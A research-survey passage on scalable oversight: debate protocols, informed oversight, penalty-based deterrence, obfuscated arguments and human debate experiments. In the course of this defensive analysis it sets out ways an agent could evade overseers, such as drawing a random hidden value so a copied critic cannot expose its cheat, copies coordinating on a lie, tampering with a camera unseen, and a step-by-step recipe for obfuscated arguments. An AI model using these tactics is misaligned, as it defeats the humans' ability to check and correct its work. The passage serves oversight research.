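A critic with the same memory as the agent doesn't need to decipher the agent's memory. On AXRP, Barnes said that the two sides in a debate should probably be copies of the same model. Copies have the same weights, so if the agent learned a painting in training, the critic did too. This helps exactly when the log lacks the evidence. But a copy may not recognise everything it could reproduce, and copies may share blind spots, which is why experimenters have measured how far the errors of different models overlap.

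In the query model, if the agent always uses the same z, or derives it from x by a fixed rule, a copy of the agent can compute the same z and confirm the cheat with one query. But if the agent draws z at random while it works, the weights contain no trace of it, and the copy has to search the same 2^80 candidates as any other critic. Training an agent against its own copy would therefore tend to favour cheating with a random z.

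The overseer can counter this by controlling the randomness. Computer programs usually generate their random numbers from a starting value called a seed. An overseer that saves the seed and all the agent's inputs can rerun the agent's work exactly, including z, and copy the agent as it was at any point in that work.

In *Writeup*, a 2019 progress report on debate research at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used copies of this kind in a rule they called cross-examination. Unlike the procedure of the same name for checking a long record of gates, this rule lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a particular claim. The debater may ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The copies cannot communicate with one another, so a dishonest debater must either settle every detail of its story in advance or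 risk contradicting itself.

Barnes and colleagues designed the rule to stop debaters from changing what they had meant by an ambiguous claim. It also looks useful for finding hidden flaws, because the copy knows z. If each copy had a one in ten chance of revealing the truth, questioning ten copies would expose the cheat 65% of the time. But the copies are still on the agent's side, and they can all tell the same simple lie, that they picked y at random, without contradicting each other.

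The overseer would do better to change the copy's reward. If the copy becomes the critic with the agent's memory intact, it earns more by revealing z than by hiding it. This is close to Christiano's suggestion that two machine intelligences might share a mental state, and in the query model it works as long as the overseer makes the copy before the agent has discarded z. It also assumes that the copy starts working for the critic's reward. If training has given the agent a lasting aim of its own, the copy might keep protecting the answer.

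### Rewarding the agent for giving itself away

An agent that reports honestly on its own output can lower its score. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, tried to remove this conflict by having the overseer score an action before reading its explanation, then reward the explanation separately if it contains something new. An agent that has found a way to deceive the overseer does best by using it and explaining it at the same time, because both the action and the explanation earn a high reward.

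Once the overseer has heard a trick explained, the trick stops earning reward. The overseer remembers the explanation, gives the same sort of action a low score, and does not reward the same explanation again. Each action is a separate episode, so the agent has no reason to give up reward now to save a trick for later.

Whether this works depends on how far an explanation generalises. An agent that reveals that it copies paintings from a certain archive and reverses them has given the overseer a way to catch other copies, but an agent that names only the one painting it copied can go on to use the remaining 999,999. Saunders acknowledged that the proposal does not help with deceptions that have no generalisable explanation. The query model seems to be such a case, because the overseer already knows how the trick works, and learning one z does not help it find the next.

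Saunders listed two further difficulties. The agent gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. An agent may also be able to deceive well before it can explain the deception, and until then nobody can tell that anything is wrong.

### Rare detection and large penalties

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders accepts that the overseer will miss almost every cheat. He proposes that the overseer use any method that detects cheating with some probability above zero, and make up for the low probability with a large penalty. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham's version of this idea from 1789.

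Let b be the reward for honest work, g the extra reward from cheating without detection, p the probability of detection and L the penalty. An agent that cheats expects b + g − pL, and an honest agent gets b. Honesty therefore pays better when

pL > g.

Suppose a critic has time to compare each picture with 1,000 of the million possible sources. If it picks them at random, it detects a copy with probability p = 1/1000. If copying gains the agent g = 0.2 points, the penalty must be more than 200 points to deter copying. With a penalty of 300, an agent that copies gains 0.2 points but loses an average of 0.3 to the penalty, so it scores 0.1 lower on average than if it had been honest.

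The random choice helps if the critic makes it after the agent has submitted its picture. No source is then safe to copy, so the agent cannot learn to copy only from safe ones.

The formula also covers the query model. Saunders has the overseer draw a random z and test it, which exposes a cheat with probability 1/2^80. In theory, a penalty above 2.4 × 10^23 points is then enough to deter cheating.

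False accusations make things harder. Let f be the probability that the overseer wrongly penalises honest work. An honest agent now expects b − fL, and honesty pays better only when

(p − f)L > g.

If the overseer penalises a copy with probability p = 1/1000 and an original with probability f = 1/2000, the penalty must exceed 400 points to deter copying. At that level, an honest agent loses an average of 0.2 points per picture, as much as it could gain by cheating. If 2,000 of 10,000 pictures are copies, the overseer will penalise two copies and four originals on average. If f rises to 9/10,000, the penalty must exceed 2,000 points and the average loss from honest work is 1.8 points per picture. An agent that earns one point for an honest picture would then decline the job if it could. Once f reaches p, no penalty is large enough to deter copying.

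So a critic that rarely catches cheats has to make false accusations even more rarely. This is feasible when the critic must produce the source painting and the overseer looks at it, but not when the critic can report only a suspicion, because even a 1% false-alarm rate is ten times the detection rate in this example.

#### Setting the penalty

The overseer also has to know roughly what p is, and p varies from case to case. Saunders's example is an agent that writes critical essays and must not plagiarise from a library too big for the overseer to search. Suppose the library has 10,000 books, the overseer compares each essay with one of them at random, and the penalty for a match is 3,000 points. The agent loses 0.3 points on average for an essay that happens to resemble one book, and 1.5 for an essay that resembles five.

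An honest agent that hasn't read the whole library can't be sure of avoiding such accidents. There are many books about Shakespeare, so an essay on him is more likely to resemble several of them. If the chance of resembling five is 10%, an agent that writes about Shakespeare loses an average of 0.15 points even if it does nothing wrong. It may write about an obscure blog post instead, even when the Shakespeare essay would be worth more to the overseer. Saunders also noted a worse effect, which is that an agent unsure whether an action is forbidden will prefer the version that would be hardest to detect, lowering the overseer's detection rate further.

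Both effects would disappear if the overseer knew the detection probability in each case and set the penalty in inverse proportion to it. An essay that resembled five books would then carry a penalty of 600 points instead of 3,000, and the average loss would be 0.3 points however many books an essay resembled. Saunders called this knowledge unrealistic and suggested using a low estimate of p instead. That keeps the penalty high enough to deter an agent that knows it is cheating, but removes only part of the excessive caution.

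#### Knowing where to look

The method also needs a set of hints that is certain to include at least one that would expose the cheat. The hints are books for plagiarism and strings of the right length for the query model. It is much less clear what they should be for an arbitrary hidden flaw. Saunders proposed using locations in the agent's memory, or every possible string up to some great length, since one of those strings must be a clear explanation of what the agent did. Nearly all the others are gibberish that the overseer can ignore, but Saunders warned that some might persuade the overseer that a safe action is forbidden, which would raise f.

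Taylor and colleagues had the same problem with the agent's report. A list of sources would reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message. If the agent can also commit a third offence that nobody has considered, it isn't clear what form of report would be open-ended enough to reveal all three.

#### Learning from a penalty that almost never comes

Readers of the proposal also objected that an agent learning by trial and error may meet the penalty too rarely in training to learn from it. If each cheat is caught with probability p = 1/1000, an agent that cheats a thousand times has a 37% chance of never being caught. Estimating an average reward to within ε takes roughly as many examples as the variance of the reward divided by ε². With a penalty of 300 points the variance is about 90, so the agent needs some 9,000 cheats to detect that cheating leaves it 0.1 points worse off on average. In the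 query model it would have to cheat about 10^24 times before the first penalty, so in practice training would reward the cheating every time.

A sufficiently intelligent agent might not need to experience penalties, because it could work out the expected penalty from a description of the rules. The reply was that such an agent cares about reward only in the ways its training has taught it to, so the penalties must appear somewhere in training. The overseer could add them by showing the agent made-up examples of plagiarism with the right penalties. But the agent might then learn only that those kinds of plagiarism are penalised, which is a serious weakness when the aim is to deter offences nobody has thought of yet.

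A critic can raise p by using its best guess about where the evidence is instead of drawing a hint at random, and any access to the agent's memory or logs improves that guess. Raising p from 1/1000 to 1/10 cuts the minimum penalty from 200 points to 2 and makes the penalty common enough to learn from. This brings back the problem of reading the agent's internal state, but catching one cheat in ten is much easier than catching nine in ten.

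Training the critic also requires knowing which of its findings are real. This is easy in the query model, because a trainer can make cheating answers and keep each z. It is harder for flaws that nobody knows how to produce or confirm. A commenter on *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a research agenda from the AI research group Transluce, asks how to train AI overseers when their findings are no longer easy to verify. The commenter's examples are code that wins reward by a trick subtle enough to fool expert programmers, and an AI that deliberately does poor work on safety research.

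## When the critic knows but cannot convince the overseer

A critic that finds a flaw lowers the agent's score only if it can convince the overseer that the flaw is real. This is easy when the critic identifies a painting that the agent copied, because the overseer can compare the two pictures. But a critic may know that an output is bad and have no evidence to show, or the overseer may be sure that the output is good. The critic's reason may also rest on concepts or experience that the overseer lacks, or the refutation may be too long for anyone to go through. These obstacles need different remedies, and most of the theory addresses refutations that are too long.

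### Nothing to show

The simplest case is a coin toss, described by Irving and colleagues, that two AIs see and the judge does not. If one AI says "heads" and the other says "tails", and neither can offer evidence, a judge who started at 50% has no reason to change that estimate. A critic that shares the agent's memory could be in the same position. It may read in that memory that step 40 of a plan will disable a camera, but an overseer who cannot read the memory has only the critic's word for it. The critic needs to make a claim the overseer can test, for example by running step 40 on a spare camera.

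Sometimes the evidence exists but its owner wants to keep it secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cryptography, can establish certain statements without revealing the secret behind them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result about such secrecy to debates that rely on a black box the players can query but not inspect. The debate would have to hide one side's secret proof from the opponent and the judge together, since those two might cooperate. So if a flaw shows up only in someone's medical records, a critic may have to choose between disclosing the records and losing the argument.

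### An overseer who is already sure

Suppose an overseer puts the chance that a plan is dangerous at 1%, and the critic raises a point that is ten times as likely to come up about a dangerous plan as about a safe one. The overseer's estimate rises to about 9%, and the overseer still approves the plan. Two more independent points of the same strength would raise the estimate to 50% and then 91%. If the debate ends after the first point, the critic loses despite being right, and training teaches it to leave that point out next time.

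More evidence helps less when the overseer's mistaken beliefs support one another. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) argued that wrong beliefs come in sets, so people can explain away any evidence against one by appealing to another. If so, people with opposed worldviews cannot go through a proof together and agree on each step. This is a serious problem for debate, which works by narrowing a dispute to one step that the overseer judges correctly.

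### Reasons the overseer cannot follow

An expert can often be right to feel 90% confident without being able to write, in any reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano's explanation is that the expert has concepts that make a short argument possible. The expert may trust those concepts because of experience and be unable to derive them from simpler principles. Barnes gave the example of a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean.

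AI systems learn a great deal from their training data. Barnes told Filan, who hosts AXRP, that a debater might defend a rule of thumb by saying that it worked on all its training data. The judge would have to go through the data to check that, and cannot do so for every such claim. A sample of past cases would help only if the judge could tell which ones resemble the present case, and that may be what the AI has learned to recognise.

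The critic can instead replace each unfamiliar concept with a longer argument in terms the overseer understands. The resulting argument can be enormous, and Barnes and Christiano found that long arguments create a separate problem.

### What the human debates found

Barnes, Christiano and several collaborators tested debate with people playing the AIs. Debaters who knew a good deal of physics argued about physics problems, and online workers judged the debates. The first judges did poorly, apparently because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. The researchers then accepted only workers who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would still be hard for them.

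Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

| How a dishonest debater could win | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoid precise answers and steer away from weak points | Each side states claims and objections in a fixed format, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Make true statements that together mislead | Either side may debate whether the statements support the answer |
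| Use an ambiguous phrase and choose its meaning later | Cross-examination of a copy of the debater from the moment it used the phrase |
| Return to the same question for ever | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next branch |
| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | Score the probabilities, not just who came closer |

A person cannot be copied for cross-examination, so in one version a teammate answered the questions, having seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

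Debaters must give up points to choose the next branch, which stops loops because anyone who keeps returning to the same question keeps losing points. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up points to choose. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one of them is selected at random to choose.

A logarithmic scoring rule discourages debaters from overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. A debater who says 99.99% will be closer to the outcome than one who honestly says 98% whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. But overclaiming gains only about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

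None of these rules helps when the honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but doesn't know where.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

The recipe starts with an answer, true or false, that the agent must defend. The agent picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The agent claims that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each claim in the same way.

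For example, suppose the agent claims that a plan will leave a camera running. Both sides know from experience that such plans cut the camera off, but neither knows how this one does it. The agent makes two claims:

- The camera has its own power supply.
- If the camera has its own power supply, the plan leaves it running.

If the supply is shared, the first claim is false. If the camera has its own supply, the second claim is false, because the plan cuts the camera off some other way. The critic knows that exactly one claim is false but can only guess which.

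Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion and let A, B and C be statements that each have an even chance of being true. The agent first claims A and "if A, then F", then splits each into two further claims.

| Claim | False when |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
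| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. Full access to the agent's memory doesn't help the critic, because the agent doesn't know where the error is either.

Barnes and Christiano thought such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They judged this from the trees of claims they had drawn up, and reported no success rate. When a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the errors in the arguments, Barnes said they hadn't done so systematically.

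### A number that nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large secret primes. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test which shows that it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

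At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who always knew could keep halving the range and find a factor after about 2,000 choices, which would solve a problem that cryptographers rely on being hard. In the earlier debate about counting primes, an honest critic with enough computing power could do the count. Here even a very capable critic can't tell which claim is false, although both sides can quickly confirm that factors exist.

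The dishonest debater can respond the same way, by saying that it can't locate the error but that the proof of the test's reliability must contain one.

Barnes and Christiano admit that this example probably wouldn't defeat a debate in practice. The two arguments look different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failure to find an error would then count in favour of the proof but mean little about the factors. The judge could also reject arguments of the second kind. A reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, which seems a fair question when the proof is short. Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics arguments because those lacked such an obvious difference.

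### What the overseer sees

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. If the overseer checks ten at random, the chance of finding the wrong one is 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the overseer sees ten correct steps, just as with an honest argument. An overseer who initially thought an error was 50% likely should now think it is 49.7% likely. To bring that down to 5%, the overseer would have to check about 950 steps.

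The debaters' statements don't settle the matter, because in both cases one side says an error is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. An honest agent would like to add that the critic would have pointed to an error if there were one. But this may not be true, and even if it is, the agent may not know it, or may know it only from experience that it can't convey to the overseer.

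Length and complexity are poor signs of dishonesty, because honest arguments can also be long and complex. Barnes and Christiano wrote out one honest argument as a tree of claims, and less than half of the tree contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side, which the two researchers thought was probably too much to ask. The judge also can't reject an argument because it differs from how the debater reached its conclusion, since an honest debater may have used an intuition that it now has to justify or replace.

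A reader suggested a second debate about whether the first argument is of the suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the critic's reasons to be hard to defend for the same reason the physicist's feeling that an approach will get messy is hard to defend.

### Why bounded debaters reach only MA

Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano extended this to NEXP, a still larger class, by adding cross-examination. They concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, the overseer can trust only conclusions in MA.

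MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin provides a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices. MA resembles NP, except that Arthur may make a mistake with some small probability. Many computer scientists expect MA to be much smaller than PSPACE.

The limit arises because the debaters can no longer find their way through an argument too large to search. If they can write out the whole argument and check every step, the overseer can trust the result, but then there is little need for an elaborate debate. Both sides could submit complete proofs, and an AI trained to imitate human judgement could check them for errors.

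Random checks can still work if a false conclusion requires many false steps. If at least 250 of the 1,000 steps must be wrong, ten random checks have about a 94% chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano therefore expected debate to work when an argument is small or robust in this way, but believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, still requires the whole argument to be written out but reduces the rest of the work. The name refers to efficiency for both the honest AI and the overseer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), by the protocol's designers, uses Robert Moses to illustrate why the overseer needs help. Moses never held elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him great power, and the legislators who passed them did not realise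 how much power a few key phrases assigned. Checking every phrase of every draft would take expert lawyers a long time, so the designers want an equally skilled opponent to point to the phrase that matters.

The overseer first describes a task as a procedure in ordinary language, some steps of which need human judgement. One might be a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, which requires someone to decide whether each study has clear methodological flaws. The debate then has three moves:

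1. The agent carries out the procedure and writes down every step, including its prediction of what a person would decide at each point.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The overseer checks that step. If it is correct the agent wins, and otherwise the critic wins.

If the agent has 1,000 studies to assess, it makes 1,000 predictions and the overseer checks at most one. An honest critic can check all 1,000, so it will find any wrong prediction. If the task is to find a plan but the procedure only tests whether a plan is good, the agent states the plan first.

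People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version has the agent predict a probability for each judgement. The two AIs jointly draw an answer with that probability. If the critic disputes the probability, the overseer asks for several human judgements and compares the results.

The theorem guarantees that the honest side can win even if its opponent does far more work. The honest side's work exceeds that of carrying out the procedure by at most a logarithmic factor. The number of human judgements stays constant as the procedure gets longer. This removes the assumption of unlimited computing power, but only for procedures that the agent can write out in steps a person can judge.

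Explaining an AI's work in steps a human can follow can require a very long record. Suppose an AI does a task in 1,000 steps of its own, and explaining each one takes 1,000 human-sized steps. The full record has a million steps. The agent could instead write out its own 1,000 steps, let the critic choose one, and expand only that one, for a total of 2,000. But if the agent chooses steps whose truth neither it nor the critic knows, the critic cannot tell which to expand and may have to examine all million.

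The designers considered letting the critic set a trap, meaning a problem whose answer the critic already knows. In the factoring case, the critic could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of the agent about the product. If the copy claims to know that a certain range contains no factor, the critic can reveal a factor in that range. However, the copy can say that it doesn't know. The traps must also look like the real problem, and the designers found problems for which making such traps is too hard. They did not know how to make the protocol work in general.

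### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the critic, called the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the error. The agent, called the prover, has to show that an estimate is wrong. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the first version, which appeared in 2025.

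The game has d rounds of splitting and a number ρ (rho), which measures how sensitive an argument may be to errors.

1. The agent answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches the agent's answer, the agent earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. The agent says whether the critic's latest probability is too high, about right or too low, and splits the claim into subclaims.
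3. The critic gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these determines whether the original claim would hold. Count this as 1 if it would and 0 if not, and subtract the critic's earlier probability. The agent earns the difference if it said "too low", loses it if it said "too high", and gets nothing if it said "about right".
4. The agent chooses a subclaim, and the next round begins with the critic's probability for it. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before.
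5. After the last split, a human judgement replaces the random draw, and the agent's gain or loss counts in full.

Whatever the agent gains, the critic loses.

The false claim about the camera shows how this helps. The critic gives a 0% chance that the camera stays on. When the agent splits the claim in two, the critic gives each part a 50% chance of being true, with exactly one of them true. These probabilities agree with the original 0%, so the agent earns nothing. The agent then picks one part and splits it again. The critic gives each new part 75%, then 87.5% in the next round. After ten splits, the last claim has a probability of 1,023/1,024.

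If the agent says that this is too low, it gains 1/1,024 of a point when the claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. Since the claim is true 1,023 times out of 1,024, the agent's average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the critic defeats the obfuscated argument without knowing where the error is.

Now suppose the camera does stay on, and all 1,024 claims are true. A dishonest critic can give the same probabilities as before. The agent says "too low" at the end and is always right, but gains only 1/1,024 of a point. The reward favours the honest argument, but by so little that it would take a great many debates to detect the difference in training.

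#### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid such tiny rewards by requiring arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. This must hold however the errors in different subclaims are related.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supportive studies (one-sixth of all studies) would have to be wrong to reverse the verdict. So ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance of a wrong verdict. If an argument instead needs all of its 1,000 subclaims to be true, ρ is 1,000. A 0.1% chance of error in each subclaim could then make the conclusion certain to be wrong, because exactly one subclaim might be wrong every time.

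The theorem has two parts. If the agent has a ρ-stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any critic. And for any strategy the agent adopts, there is a critic that holds its average reward to

(share of questions the agent answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η (eta) is an error that the critic can shrink by doing more work. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an agent that is always right can earn at least 1/256 of a point, or about 0.0039. One that is right 60% of the time gets at most about 0.0023 plus η, so accuracy pays if η is small enough.

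The second part doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument won't help a dishonest agent. But an honest agent whose only argument is unstable may also lose, so the overseer misses some true answers in exchange for protection against false ones.

The critic's work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For q = 10, that factor alone is about a billion, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. They prove that a suitable critic exists by describing a procedure that would construct it, but nobody could run the procedure because it needs the true answers. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training finds such a critic. They recommend updating the critic several times for each update of the agent, so that the agent always faces a critic close to the best reply to the agent's current strategy.

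The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the agent may still win with a false answer to a particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in the human judgements to future protocols.

### How much this changes

Barnes discussed the protocol with its designers when it first appeared. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She thought an overseer could always have rejected every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples.

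One reply was that the result should be significant to the many people who knew about the problem but had not realised that it affected only the acceptance of true answers. The designers acknowledged that they had not shown whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes suggested that the people in her experiments might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could show when the debaters would have found an error if there were one. Both sides wanted more experiments with people, and the designers' side thought most later studies had been too weak to detect the problem.

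Barnes seems right that the original difficulty remains. In the camera example, the protocol protects the overseer from the false argument but gives the true one almost no reward. The designers specify precisely which true arguments can earn more, and further theory suggests that this limit is hard to avoid.

### A simpler protocol and a matching limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the critic reject an argument for being too sensitive. Suppose the agent claims that a majority of 99 published papers, 66 of them, support its statistical method. If most of them don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. A critic that checks one at random has a 26% chance of finding a false one, and checking ten different claims raises the chance to 96%. But if the agent says that only 50 papers support the method, a single false claim could eliminate the majority,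 and a random check would have just a 2% chance of finding it.

In the protocol, the agent splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the agent loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with higher probability for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the agent splits it in turn. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim.

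The critic needs to understand the argument's structure, but it doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Each run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 splits, this is 1/64, so 200 runs catch it about 96% of the time. If each split produces 99 subclaims, the overseer judges only 200 claims in those runs, while the full tree has 970,299 final claims.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for every individual question that has a suitable argument, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But both protocols cover the same class of problems, and an honest agent still loses if every argument it can find is too sensitive.

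Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only human judgements, without access to how people reach them. The number of judgements must grow in proportion to ρ^d. For an argument with 1,024 necessary claims, an overseer who wants to be right 95% of the time needs at least 922 judgements, even with an honest critic's help.

Getting past this limit would require some knowledge of how the judgements work. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Chen, Kalai and Xi that covers cases where the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Mathematicians have built much stronger proof systems by using the internal structure of a computation, but doing the same for human judgement would be a little like reading the code that implements it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

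### When training learns faster than people can

A better protocol does not make up for an overseer who lacks the concepts needed to understand the flaw. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope. AI assistants would then honestly help people do science, which in the report includes all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding. Christiano and colleagues still expected this to fail in some cases.

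Their reason is that the agent learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the agent's parameters to improve its predictions, while people learn from experiments, arguments and explanations. There is no particular reason to expect the same knowledge to be equally easy to acquire both ways. For example, training an AI to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one to explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

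An agent might then tamper with a camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that neither people nor their assistants understand, corrupting the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to everyone else. A critic with the agent's knowledge could predict the tampering but might not be able to explain it within the available budget. Scientists might come to understand the fact with enough time and money, but ARC wanted a method that costs only slightly more than training the agent without any such safeguard.

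*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a partial answer. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held view in computer science, any computer can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and the agent's reasoning are both computations, there should be an only polynomially longer version of the agent's reasoning in steps that people can judge. But the paper concedes that this version can still be far too long. If the length is squared, ten million steps become a hundred trillion. The human version might also have to work through something as large as the agent's entire training data, which the agent has reduced to a quick rule of thumb. The argument makes it plausible that an explanation exists, but doesn't resolve ARC's objection about the amount of work required.

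*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out a related gap in theories of debate, which generally assume that the question belongs to a class for which a debate can certify the answer. The paper argues that research on overseeing capable AI should centre on learning.

Christiano and colleagues' partial answer is that people may not need to rediscover what the agent knows, because they can study the finished model. They compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world. Working out the rules from inside the simulation might take tens of thousands of years, but people with the code might see fairly soon which parts correspond to familiar objects, and the right translation might be obvious once somebody found it.

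They were not satisfied with that hope, because they wanted a procedure for recognising the right translation in any model. The agent's model might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a camera or a diamond. If people train a translator on questions they can answer themselves, it may learn to report what a person would believe after watching the footage. It would then give the right answers throughout training but fail to report tampering that no person could detect.

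## Experiments that hide information from the judge

Researchers can measure whether a judge is able to use what a critic knows. The obvious experiment needs AIs that understand far more than the judge, but most AI systems understood less than people when Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. They suggested giving the debaters more information instead, by showing them a text or picture that the judge can't see. This puts a judge of ordinary ability in much the same position as an overseer who lacks information the agent has.

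In most of these experiments, the judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer to a question about the hidden text. Two debaters who have the text argue for opposite answers. Researchers then compare the judge's accuracy with accuracy under up to three other conditions. With no help, the judge sees only the question and the answers, so accuracy should be near 50%. With full access, the judge reads the text. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for whichever answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions.

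Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the AI learns to sound right. Debate can beat this baseline easily. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge 90% of the time, whether it argues for the right answer or the wrong one. The judge is then correct in 90% of the sessions where the consultant argues for the right answer and 10% of the others, which averages 50%, no better than chance. Comparing debate with a judge who has no help is therefore a harder test.

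### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few random pixels of its ink. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six (or four). A player could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. The players needed no training because a search program chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge itself.

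In the main version, the liar had to commit to one false digit before the first move, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked, so a poor choice of lie does not explain the honest player's success.

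Commitment matters because a liar who hasn't committed to one wrong digit only has to lead the judge away from the right one. The liar might make a 5 look like a 6, an 8 or a 9, depending on which pixels the honest player shows. When the liar didn't have to commit, the honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures are fairer to compare with the judge's starting accuracy, because the judge is choosing among ten digits in both cases. So about half of the headline gain with six pixels, and over two-thirds of it with four, came from making the liar commit and leaving the judge only two digits to compare.

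Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the honest player needed to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and players could reveal only pixels that contained ink.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. They played it only informally, but found it extremely hard to lie. A debater can describe any pixel in words, but an opponent who knows the description is false can reveal that pixel to prove it, and an opponent who doesn't reveal it has in effect accepted the description.

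### Short arguments about long stories

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, supporting each argument with up to three short extracts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the full story, too little time to read it.

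The extracts helped the judges, but adding the arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and extracts, and 71.7% with the story, extracts and arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading.

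The two arguments in that study did not respond to each other, which might have been the problem. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of written counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw only the story and the extracts were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. These differences are not statistically significant, so the arguments probably made little difference.

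The judges in both studies could search the story themselves, which left the debaters less to add. The debaters also could not take questions from the judges or answer counter-arguments.

### Hiding the whole story

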